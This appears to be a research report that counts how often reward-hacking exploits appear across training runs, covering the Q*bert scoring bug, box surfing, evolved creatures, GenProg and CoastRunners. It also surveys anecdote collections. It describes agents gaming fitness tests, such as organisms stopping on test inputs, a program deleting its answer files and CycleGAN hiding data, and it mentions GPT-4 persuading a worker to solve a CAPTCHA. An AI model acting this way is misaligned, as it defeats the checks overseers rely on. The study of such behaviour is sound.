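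Chi and colleagues describe one recorded run that began with empty playbooks. Hiders built shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used ramps to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). They do not report ramp defence or box surfing, and do not say whether an agent in their version can still push itself along while standing on a box. If it cannot, surfing would be impossible however long the agents played.

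Chi and colleagues caution against using the numbers to compare learning speed directly, since their agents already knew about tools and OpenAI's started from random parameters. Prior knowledge would also make it harder to count how many runs discovered box surfing. OpenAI's experiment was widely reported, so a pretrained model may well have learned about the trick from text. If agents in several runs then surfed, they might all be drawing on the same description, so their surfing could not count as independent discoveries.

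## The Q*bert scoring bug found by evolution strategies

There is better data on the Q*bert bug, the best-known exploit in an Atari game, than on box surfing. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents on Q*bert with the same algorithm and settings, and published the average score of each. One of the three learned to use the bug, which is worth nearly a million points, and succeeded in 8 of its 30 evaluation episodes.

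The player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends when every cube has changed. Enemies chase the character, including a purple, spring-shaped creature called Coily. The agents played the version for the Atari 2600 home console.

### Canonical evolution strategies

Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to know whether a basic algorithm from the 1970s, canonical ES, could match the more elaborate evolution strategy that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) had introduced for Atari games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, canonical ES adds noise to 798 copies of the parameter vector $\theta_t$, plays one episode with each and moves the vector towards the 50 that scored highest. If copy $i$ has the parameters $\theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise,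 the new vector is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln j}{\sum_{k=1}^{50}(\ln 50.5 - \ln k)},$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is now the noise vector of the best copy, $\varepsilon_2$ that of the second best, and so on.

The weights $w_j$ fall steeply, from 8.2% of the total for the best copy to 0.02% for the fiftieth. They depend only on rank, so a copy that wins by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by 25. A rare exploit can still spread quickly. If the ten best copies, just over 1% of all copies, hit a high-scoring bug, they determine about half of the next step because they hold 51% of the weight.

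The algorithm of Salimans and colleagues uses all the copies and gives them weights that rise evenly with rank, so the best of 798 copies gets only about 0.25% of the total weight. This difference might make canonical ES faster to adopt a lucky discovery, but also faster to adopt changes that scored well only by chance, since each copy plays only one episode.

### The experiment

The team chose eight Atari games and trained each algorithm three times on each game. Salimans and colleagues had not released their Atari code, so the team wrote its own version with their help. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, which the team labelled "5 hours" because it would have taken that long with 800 processors. The team also saved the agent from each run after two hours or a billion frames of play, whichever came first, and labelled it "1 hour".

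Each agent then played 30 evaluation episodes. Each episode began with up to 30 steps in which the agent did nothing, so that the game did not always start the same way. Losing a life did not end the episode, which allowed agents to learn strategies that span several lives. Episodes lasted at most 25,000 steps.

The scores below are means over the 30 episodes, with standard deviations.

| Q*bert agents | Canonical ES | Salimans and colleagues' ES, re-implemented |
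|---|---|---|
| After "1 hour" | 8,000 ± 0 | 8,275 ± 0 |
| | 6,625 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 |
| | 5,850 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
| After "5 hours" | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

For comparison, *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021), a study of another learning method, lists 163.9 points for random play and 13,455 for a human.

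Salimans and colleagues had reported only 147.5 points after one hour, which is worse than random play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute most of the differences between their version and the original to the limit on episode length, which Salimans and colleagues adjusted during training. Chance may also have contributed. Fuks, Awad and colleagues point out in a follow-up from the same university, *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, that the original figure came from a single run. The scores of the three re-implemented runs differed by a factor of more than six at the same stage.

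### Luring an enemy off the pyramid

The team described two unusual strategies in this game. In one, the agent collects some points but does not try to finish the first level. It waits until Coily is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, the agent earns points for the kill, and the cycle starts again.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues have given two explanations of why the agent can keep doing this. In their preprint of February 2018, they wrote that the agent loses a life with each jump but earns enough points for killing Coily to gain a new one. In the version published that July, they wrote that the game does not count the jump as a lost life, for a reason they did not know, and called this a known bug. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, also give the second explanation. News coverage from before the correction, such as the BBC's _AI finds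 novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game_, repeats the first.

The second explanation is probably right, because players had described the same effect independently. The Atari Compendium, a catalogue of quirks in Atari games, describes a trick in which the player jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, without losing a life. It lists the agent's trick separately, as a similar jump to the left. In a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), a player called FujiSkunk describes a version that works every time.

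If the points earned the agent enough extra lives to replace the ones it lost, it would have found a loophole in rules that were working as written. But if the game does not count the death, the agent used a programming error.

Neither version of the paper identifies the run that learned the lure or says how many runs did. The scores don't show this either, so all that is known about the lure's frequency is that at least one run learned it.

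### How the scoring bug works

In the other strategy, the agent completes the first level, but the game does not advance to the second. The cubes blink, and the agent hops around seemingly at random, gaining points until the episode reaches its time limit. Lehman and colleagues note that the on-screen counter can only display scores up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

A player called Glen Sampson reproduced the bug on a real console, which ruled out some players' suspicion that the fault lay in the emulator, the program that imitates the console. According to the Atari Compendium, triggering the bug requires copying the agent's moves and pausing slightly after completing the level, before making the next jump. Without the pause, a red Coily appears and the next level begins normally.

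This sensitivity to timing may be why the agent often failed. The idle steps at the start of an episode delay all of its later moves, and even a small delay could make it miss the bug.

Nobody has confirmed the cause. In 2020, a user called ChildOfCv proposed an explanation in a thread that LS650 (2018) began on the same forum. The game counts down a bonus at the end of each level and stores the timer for this countdown directly after a list of the enemies' horizontal positions. ChildOfCv suggests that Coily makes one move too many as the level ends and lands in a row below the pyramid. The game would then keep writing Coily's position over the timer, so the countdown would never reach zero. ChildOfCv had not tested this theory.

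In a statement to The Register, quoted in Alphr's _AI learns to cheat at Q*bert in a way no human has_, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained how they think training found the bug. The agent first had to learn, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. The researchers suspect that one noisy copy then hit the bug, came first in its round and received the largest weight. This would have moved the parameter vector towards a region where more copies hit the bug, which reinforced the shift.

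They also thought that the bug might appear only after moves that look wasteful, such as losing a life. A forum user who watched the video noted that the agent wasted three lives in quick succession and finished the level on its last. If such moves are needed to trigger the bug, methods that learn from each small reward would be less likely to find it. Canonical ES compares only the total scores of whole episodes, so it does not penalize a copy for an early loss if that copy still finishes with a high score.

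Lehman and colleagues call the bug previously unknown, and the BBC reported that no human player was believed to have found it. Two players on the forum disagree. FujiSkunk remembered seeing the same bug often enough to recognise it as a bug, but could never trigger it reliably and always died before gaining much from it. The other recalled seeing it once on a real console. Both wrote after the news had spread, so the video may have influenced their memories. If they are right, players had been encountering the bug for years without learning to exploit it.

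### One run in three and eight episodes in thirty

The preprint says that the agent with the bug got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes. It does not say which of the three runs in the table this was, but the scores make it clear. Suppose that $k$ of the 30 episodes each score $H$ points and the rest each score $L$. Then

$$\text{mean} = L + \frac{k}{30}(H-L), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{k(30-k)}}{30}\,(H-L).$$

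The top run has a standard deviation of 433,050, so with $k = 8$ the gap $H - L$ is about 979,000 points. The mean of 263,242 then gives $L \approx 2{,}100$ and $H \approx 981{,}000$. These values fit the team's description of a score close to a million when the bug works and a low score when it does not.

Other counts fit less well. The low scores would have to be negative if there were nine successes, and would have to average about 24,000, nearly twice the human score, if there were seven. The mean and standard deviation therefore point to eight successes even without the preprint's count.

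Real episode scores would not take exactly two values, so 2,100 is a rough figure. If the low scores averaged 5,000, the successful episodes would have averaged about 973,000 with a standard deviation of about 125,000. Under either estimate, the agent scored lower than a typical human when it did not trigger the bug.

The other two canonical runs did not use the bug in any evaluation episode. The middle run scored 16,673.3 ± 6.2 before rounding, which is what 28 episodes of 16,675 points and two of 16,650 would produce. The bottom run's scores varied more, but one value among $n$ can lie at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. For 30 episodes with a mean of 5,137 and a standard deviation of 4,094, no single score can exceed about 27,200.

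Only one of the three finished agents learned the exploit, and that agent used it successfully in only 27% of its evaluation episodes. One success in three runs is weak evidence about how often training finds the bug, since it is compatible with any frequency from 0.8% to 91%.

The second figure is more precise, but it describes only one network. If the 30 episodes were independent, the 95% interval for the agent's success rate would be 12 to 46%. They were probably not quite independent, because some were probably repeats of others. Most of the agents in the table scored exactly the same in all 30 episodes, which suggests that only the initial delay varied, and there were at most 31 possible delays.

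Training runs and evaluation episodes are easy to confuse here. Chrabaszcz released the agent in *Canonical_ES_Atari*, the paper's code repository, with instructions to rerun it until the bug appears. According to the instructions, the bug appeared in 8 of 30 "runs", meaning evaluation episodes. Someone who took these for training runs would conclude that about a quarter of training runs find the bug, and would think that estimate was based on ten times as many training runs as there were.

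Later accounts left out the count. The version published in July 2018 describes the bug but doesn't say how often the agent managed to use it. Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of runs or episodes. Alphr reported that the agent had learned to exploit the bug every time it played.

### How the choice of average changes the result

With one enormous score among three, the summary depends heavily on which average a researcher picks.

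| Summary of the three "5-hour" runs | Canonical ES | Re-implemented rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95,017 | 7,383 | 12.9 |
| Median | 16,673 | 5,075 | 3.3 |
| Lowest run | 5,137 | 4,300 | 1.2 |

No canonical run scored close to the mean of 95,017. The eight successful episodes, out of 90, account for more than 90% of the total points. The median better represents a typical run, but it does not reveal the bug, since it would be the same if the top run had scored 20,000 instead of 263,242.

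Lehman and colleagues write that the exploit raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million, but the higher figure comes from the agent's successful episodes. The agent averaged 263,242 over all its evaluation episodes, and the median run did not reach the old record.

The ranking of the algorithms can reverse depending on whether they are compared by mean score or by how often one outscores the other. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the best canonical run with the best rival run, and likewise for the second and third. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which measures how often a score from one group beats a score from the other, regardless of the margin. The rival's best run scored 12,775 in every episode. If the 22 failed episodes of the best canonical run all scored less than that, the canonical run wins only 27% of the comparisons. The rival then comes out ahead with a p-value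 of about 0.001, even though the canonical run's mean score is about 20 times higher.

Both results are correct because they measure different things. The mean is the right measure for someone who wants the most points over many games. The Mann–Whitney test comes closer to measuring which agent would score higher in a single game.

The experiment cannot show that canonical ES is better at finding the bug. None of the three runs of the other algorithm exploited the bug in evaluation, since each scored the same modest total every time. But if both algorithms were equally likely to find the bug and exactly one of the six runs found it, there would be a 50% chance that the run used canonical ES.

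### When the run found the bug

The team sorted the three runs by score separately for each algorithm and training time, so the rows of the scores table do not follow individual runs. The agent that ended with 263,242 points may earlier have had 8,000, 6,625 or 5,850.

The table still narrows down when the exploit began. All three canonical agents saved at the earlier point scored 8,000 or less in every evaluation episode, so none was using the bug yet. The run that found it must have started using it between that point and the end of training.

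The other two runs might have found the bug with more time, but more training did not always help. The lowest score after "5 hours" is below all three scores after "1 hour", so the run with that score had got worse.

Sorting is harmless when comparing two algorithms' best and worst results, but it hides how the agent reached the exploit. The runs' ranking at the earlier point would show whether the agent that found the bug was already playing best. That might be expected if the team is right that the agent first had to come close to completing the level, but even that would be hard to establish from one example.

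### Other runs that might have found it

The team chose to average 50 copies after trying 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 400, with three canonical runs each. If the three runs with 50 are the ones in the table, that makes 18 canonical runs per game. The paper plots the scores of these runs but does not discuss whether any run outside the table used the bug, and the code repository mentions only one agent that does.

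These runs don't establish a frequency of 1 in 18, because some of the other 15 may also have found the bug. Those 15 also averaged over a different number of copies than the three in the table. This may matter a great deal, because a single high-scoring copy has far more influence on the next step when there are 10 copies than when there are 400.

The search over settings also makes the figure of one in three less reliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that the best number varied by game but used 50 for all games, without explaining why. If the Q*bert scores influenced that choice, a setting in which one run had hit the bug was more likely to end up in the table, and the table would overstate how often canonical ES finds the bug in general.

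The preprint counts it as an advantage of evolution strategies that separate runs tend to reach qualitatively different solutions, since this can mean better exploration. But the conclusion of the July version treats the high variance between runs as a problem, and suggests training several solutions in parallel and giving more computing time to the promising ones. That would probably produce more agents that exploit the bug, because an agent that scored 263,242 would be among those given more time.

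Runs varied much less in some games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs of both algorithms learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out. The paper doesn't give an exact number, but the contrast suggests that chance matters more for some strategies than for others. An agent can easily learn to dive and shoot from a random start, but it has to nearly complete a level before it can find the scoring bug.

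### Later high scores

An agent's score in this game does not establish whether it used the scoring bug. The lure also gives unlimited points, and the Atari Compendium notes that players can use its older version to pass 100,000 without leaving the first pyramid. A sufficiently good agent could presumably also pass 100,000 by completing one level after another. The 22 failed episodes show that a low score does not rule out the bug.

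Scores in other Atari games can mislead for different reasons. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), a study of how to test Atari agents fairly, describes an emulator fault that affects Asterix. When the score reaches a million, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million, which resets the total to zero. An agent that played almost perfectly therefore got seemingly random scores between zero and a million, and a weaker agent could have a higher reported score. The study found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

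To count how many runs find the Q*bert scoring bug, a researcher has to look at what the agents do. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how a program could start to do this. Its agent found an undocumented bug in another game, Montezuma's Revenge. If the agent jumps from a rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key later reappears in the first room, so the agent can repeat this forever. To detect the bug, a program first compares part of the screen with stored pictures of the room where it occurs.

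An equally simple detector for the Q*bert bug could flag any episode in which the agent keeps earning points after every cube has changed colour and the next level has failed to start. It would also distinguish the bug from the lure and from ordinary good play.

Nobody seems to have published such a count, either for canonical ES or for later high-scoring agents. The main obstacle for canonical ES in 2018 was computing time. According to Fuks and colleagues, one run in the original experiment took 4,000 processor hours, so 30 runs would have needed 120,000. They trained five runs per game instead of three in their own experiments and reported the mean evaluation scores. They also saw that canonical ES agents with good scores often fail at easy parts of a game, such as returning a simple ball in Pong.

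## Individual stories of exploits and what they say about frequency

For Q*bert, readers can work out that one training run in three found the scoring bug. Most other well-known exploits are reported with a word such as "occasionally" or "consistently" instead of a count, and it is often unclear whether the word describes runs, individuals within one population, or successive versions of an experiment.

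### Exploits in early versions of an experiment

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed simulated animals made of jointed blocks that swam, walked and jumped. Both their bodies and the small neural networks that drove their joints evolved. On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed during ten simulated seconds, and Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to get further.

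A creature can score by falling over, which takes no coordination, and its score is proportional to its height. If a uniform column of height $L$ topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by $L/2$, which over ten seconds is an average speed of $L/20$ per second. To prevent this, Sims let each creature collapse before scoring began, with friction and muscle forces switched off until its centre of mass stopped sinking.

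Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. The first simulator used Euler's method, which moves each body part in a straight line for a short time $\Delta t$ and then recalculates the forces. If a part swings to and fro at angular frequency $\omega$, as if on a spring, each step multiplies its energy by

$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2.$$

The error adds 0.01% per step for a slow movement with $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.01$ and 25% for a fast one with $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.5$. Creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly therefore gained energy from the error and swam very fast. Among the jumpers, a creature that knocked two corners of its body together in a certain way triggered a bug in the collision code that threw it into the air.

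Sims expected evolving creatures to find any such energy leak "inevitably", which implies that nearly every run would do so. He notes that the creatures in the video come from many independent simulations, and a typical one evolved about 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations. These simulations presumably took place after the repairs, so counting the falling creatures in them would not show how often runs exploited the original loophole.

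Charles Ofria had to make several repairs in a study of self-copying computer programs under high mutation rates. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to remove this advantage to study robustness to mutation alone. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

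The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Their measured copying rate was zero, so they passed the test. Ofria then made the test inputs random, as in the main environment. This helped, but programs then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors.

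Ofria's programs got past the test twice, once in each of two versions of the experiment. Each version may have had one run or many, so this can't be counted as two successes in two runs.

Repairs like these also affect which exploits appear in published results. Lehman and colleagues remark that papers conventionally report the final, successful experiments as if there had been no others. If nearly every run finds a loophole, researchers will probably notice it in the first few trials and close it before the runs they count. A loophole that only one run in fifty finds is much more likely to survive into the final experiment.

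### Runs, populations and individuals

Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, using a different simulator. Fitness was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most experiments produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but one "occasionally" produced a tall tower that stood still. If a jumper's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, the jump raises it to about 14.5 cm, so a uniform column 29 cm tall would get the same score without moving.

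Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and the foot of the pole was the block being measured. The creature kicked the foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

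"Occasionally" could refer to runs or to individuals, and the two readings can imply very different frequencies. Suppose Krcah had made 20 runs with 100 creatures each, and 5% of the final creatures were towers. Those 100 towers could all have come from one run, or five could have come from each run, so the share of runs that produced towers could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Lehman and colleagues write that the setup occasionally "resulted in" such creatures, which sounds more like runs, but they describe the later somersaulters as "some evolved individuals".

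The word "consistently" is also unclear about frequency. In NERO, a video game in which the player trains simulated robots for combat, players could put up walls to teach the robots to go round them. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went back to walking round the walls.

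A NERO training session starts with 50 robots, each with its own neural network. Every few moments, the game replaces one of the worst networks with the offspring of two better ones. Saying that robots "consistently" climbed walls could therefore mean that most robots in a team did so, or that climbing appeared in most sessions. Robots in one team don't always behave alike. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) describes a maze that one group of related robots crossed on the right while the others went left.

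For an intended skill, Stanley and colleagues distinguished the share of robots that succeeded within a population from the results across runs. They trained robots to approach an enemy and recorded how long it took for 90% of the robots on the field to learn this. Over ten runs, the average was 99.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 44.5 seconds. Similar figures for wall-climbing would show what "consistently" meant.

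Counting individuals would have been even more misleading in one experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. The fitness function compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

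Only one individual used the exploit, but all its peers benefited, so selection could not make the exploit more common. When every candidate has a perfect score, the one that deletes files has no advantage, and in the notation of the Price equation $\bar{\omega}_1$ is 1. If several runs had shared the same files, a deletion in one would have given them all perfect scores, and the runs would not have been independent.

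Sometimes a frequency word refers to repeats from a particular starting point. In another experiment in the collection, digital organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers increased the penalty for releasing it, most populations quickly lost the genes for it, but some "consistently" kept them. The researchers had restarted the second stage many times from the same population, and "consistently" refers to those restarts. The outcome was nearly certain from that population, but not from the beginning of the experiment. The surviving genes often overlapped with essential ones, so mutations could hardly remove them without doing other damage.

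Dharna and colleagues write that deep reinforcement learning agents "routinely" uncover exploits. They are describing the whole field, so the statement could be true even if each project trained a hundred agents and only one of them found an exploit.

### Fast discoveries and best strategies

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brake that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a good controller to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect solutions appeared "almost immediately", even for heavy bombers.

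The simulator stored the braking force as a number with a fixed maximum. When a program exceeds such a maximum, the number wraps around. For example, a number that can hold values up to 65,535 goes back to 0 when a program adds 1. Some controllers applied so much force that the stored value overflowed to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain, and these controllers got perfect scores for extremely violent stops.

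"Almost immediately" describes how early in a run the exploit appeared. An early appearance suggests that the exploit will appear in most runs, but a single example is weak evidence. Suppose that the exploit has the same chance of appearing in every generation, and that it appears in generation 2 of the only recorded run. The 95% interval for the average wait is then about 1 to 79 generations. If the average were 79, the exploit would not appear in 53% of 50-generation runs.

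Feldt probably saw the overflow in more than one run. Lehman and colleagues mention a search for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm before anyone suspected the simulator, and people looking for a bug usually rerun the program. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many times Feldt reran it.

Even if an exploit is the best available strategy, not every run will necessarily find it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal is to finish the race, but players score by hitting targets along the course and earn nothing directly for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players,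 and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) explains this as a fault in reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer assigns each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent for the change in that value. Over $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

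$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

A boat that returns to where it started has $s_T = s_0$ and gets no reward for the lap itself. But it gets more reward on every lap by hitting targets that reappear, so DeepMind concludes that going in circles became the optimal strategy.

An optimal strategy can still be hard to learn, because a learning algorithm starts from what the agent already does and may settle on a worse strategy. The Q*bert bug earned far more points than ordinary play, yet two of the three trained agents did not use it. The CoastRunners exploit looks easier to learn, since the boat earns points as soon as it hits each target. OpenAI describes a single agent, which could be the only one it trained or the most striking of several.

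### The cases sorted by their wording

None of the seven descriptions includes a number of runs. The wording alone supports only a rough classification.

| Exploit | Wording | What it could describe | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow in the aircraft brake | "almost immediately" | Generations before onset | Found at once, apparently by most runs |
| Climbing walls in NERO | "consistently" | Training sessions, or robots in a team | Apparently found by most runs |
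| Towers that stand still | "occasionally" | Runs, or individuals | Found now and then |
| Deleting the target files | "one of the individuals" | One candidate program | Seen once |
| Falling over instead of walking | "the creatures" | One population or many | Not stated |
| Stopping in the test environment | "the organisms" | One population or many | Not stated |
| Circling in the boat race | "an RL agent" | One trained agent | Not stated |

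We can be certain only that each exploit appeared in at least one run. Recording an exploit as "seen once" tells us no more about its frequency than recording "not stated", because it could have appeared in the only run or in one of a thousand.

### Easy loopholes and long chains of steps

An easy loophole ought to appear in nearly every run, and one that takes several unrewarded steps in very few. A simple model gives an idea of how sharp the difference can be. Suppose that an exploit needs $k$ separate changes, that each has probability $q$ of being present in a new candidate, independently of the others, and that a candidate gains nothing until it has all of them. If a run tests $N$ candidates, the chance that at least one has the exploit is

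$$1-(1-q^k)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nq^k}.$$

A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures, 240 of them new each time, tests about 24,000 creatures. If $q$ is 1 in 100, a one-step exploit is practically certain to appear. A two-step exploit appears in 91% of runs, and a three-step exploit in 2.4%. An exploit appears in 10% to 90% of runs only if $Nq^k$ is between about 0.1 and 2.3. Each extra step divides $Nq^k$ by 100, so many exploits would fall outside that range and appear almost always or almost never.

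Long chains of changes are much easier to complete if every step raises fitness. Selection then preserves each change until the next one appears, so the changes don't all have to occur at once. With 240 new creatures per generation, about two would have any given change. Even if each change took several generations to spread, a chain of ten could be complete within 100 generations. An exploit's rarity therefore depends more on the number of consecutive steps that don't raise fitness than on the total number of steps.

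Several of the cases fit this account. Sims's creatures gained fitness with every increase in height. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so an empty list passed. That exploit requires little more than a way to skip the rest of the program.

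There is no gradual route to the aircraft brake exploit, because a controller that brakes slightly too hard scores worse than a gentle one. But a controller with random settings can reach the exploit in a single step, by braking hard enough to cause an overflow on its first trial, so its early appearance is to be expected.

Ofria's programs probably needed at least two mutations in the right order. A program that mutated to copy itself faster was deleted unless it had already stopped copying on the test inputs. But stopping on those inputs had no obvious benefit for a program that did not yet copy faster. This would explain why copying rates stayed level before they rose, although Lehman and colleagues do not trace the individual mutations. Box surfing also took a long time to appear, and its early steps brought no reward.

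Krcah's towers fit less well. A taller column scores more, just as it did for Sims, so towers should have appeared in nearly every run. Perhaps "occasionally" refers to individuals, and most runs did contain a few towers. Or jumping may have hindered the evolution of towers. A column 20 cm tall has its centre of gravity at 10 cm, well below the 14.5 cm that the small jumpers reached. If extra height made jumping harder, a population of good jumpers would have had to pass through lower-scoring creatures before it could evolve tall towers. Whether a run produced jumpers or towers would then depend on chance early in the run.

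The robots in NERO consistently wiggled up vertical walls, though this looks difficult. Fifty robots that keep running into walls get many chances, which makes $N$ large. The wiggle may also be easier to produce than it looks, since how odd a behaviour seems to a person is weak evidence of what share of possible neural networks produce it.

An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici with small light-seeking robots illustrates this last point. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between them. The textbook solution drives each wheel from the sensor on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards the light. Many robots instead spun in off-centre circles that drifted towards it. Watson and Ficici found that only a tiny share of the possible settings had the delicate balance the textbook solution needed, while an extremely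 large share made a robot spin, so spinning had a much larger $q$ in the model.

But spinning also had practical advantages. It still worked at high speeds, coped better with differences between robots and was less likely to leave one stuck in a corner. It may therefore have succeeded as much because of selection as because of the number of settings that produce it. To separate the two, researchers would need to record, in each of many runs, how often each solution first appeared and how often it then spread.

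Researchers could quickly collect such a record for an actual exploit in NERO. They could restore the wall bug and have a program log when a robot first got over a wall and when most of the team could do it. Thirty training runs would take about 50 minutes if each lasted the average time that Stanley and colleagues measured for learning to approach an enemy.

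## How often collections of such stories state the number of runs

Many readers know these exploits from collections of stories rather than from the original papers. Lehman and colleagues and Dharna and colleagues each compiled a collection, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind started a public list of specification gaming examples. None of the 87 entries examined across the three states how many runs the researchers carried out.

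### How the compilers gathered the stories

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They picked a "greatest hits" collection from the 90 submissions, and everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author. They sorted the collection's 32 anecdotes into four groups. Two groups contain exploits, one of the fitness function and the other of bugs in software and hardware. The other two contain parallels with biology and legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations.

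Dharna and colleagues posted their call on social media, requesting quick summaries of cases in which AI surprised its creators, especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. The call included a sample anecdote to show the length, level of detail and "surprise factor" they wanted, but no question about the number of runs. They also approached researchers who had told them a suitable story before. Six of the 12 stories in their two sections on reward hacking contain new material, so they could have asked the researchers how many runs there had been.

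Krakovna's list is a spreadsheet. Its announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, describes it as a master list that is meant to be comprehensive and up to date. It is meant to cover behaviours that are clearly hacks, not just poor solutions. The list had around 60 examples by April 2020 (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*), and readers can submit more through a form. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has no column for the number of runs. Its eight columns are: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to that source, the person or publication that supplied the example, and a link for that credit.

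### What the entries say about runs

The counts in the table below were made for this report. Lehman and colleagues group 32 anecdotes under 27 headings, so the table counts headings. For Dharna and colleagues it covers the two sections on reward hacking, and for Krakovna's list it covers the first 51 entries of the alphabetically ordered copy.

Each entry appears in the column for the most precise information it gives about runs. A frequency word counts if it could describe runs. Words that describe individuals ("some creatures"), plays by one agent ("some rollouts") or a method in general do not count. "Almost immediately" does not count either, because it describes how soon an exploit appeared.

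Three entries are excluded because the surprise did not come from a training or evolution run that anyone could repeat under the same conditions. In one, a person evolved a picture of a car by choosing images by hand. In another, a jury accepted evolved art for an exhibition. In the third, the already trained language model GPT-4 persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

| Part of the collection | Entries | Total number of runs | Only the number of runs with the behaviour | Only a frequency word or proportion | Nothing |
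|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, exploits | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Lehman and colleagues, other surprises | 14 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Dharna and colleagues, reward hacking | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Krakovna's list, first 51 entries | 51 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |

Nine entries give some information about the number of runs, and two of these describe single runs. In the first, digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients evolved a step counter "in one run" and could then stop exactly where the trail ended. In the second, Tierra, a system of self-copying programs, produced parasites and other complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing. The Tierra entry comes closest to a full count, with one success in one completed run, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate.

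Five more entries from Lehman and colleagues have only a word or a proportion in place of a number of runs. The standing towers appeared "occasionally", and the robots in NERO "consistently" climbed walls. In a study of communication between robots, some robots "in some cases" learned to signal food where there was poison. In the entry on costly cooperative genes, the wording is "most" and "some" populations, and a complex logic function evolved in "about half" of the replicate populations.

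Dharna and colleagues use the word "often" about CycleGAN, a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. The network hid details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, which let it restore the photograph accurately.

In Krakovna's list, the words "in rare cases" come from OpenAI's statement that hiders "will learn" in rare cases to run away with a box. Learning takes place over a whole training run, so the phrase more likely refers to runs than to single games.

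Another reader might move a few entries between the last two columns, because it is debatable which words could describe runs, but the column for totals would still be empty.

Some percentages in these stories are easy to mistake for the frequency of an exploit across training runs. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained on NetHack, a dungeon game, to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The trained agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, which is not the share of training runs that found the exploit. No earlier method had come close to that success rate. The agent had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at every step, and the software recorded a success when one beside the agent looked like the Oracle.

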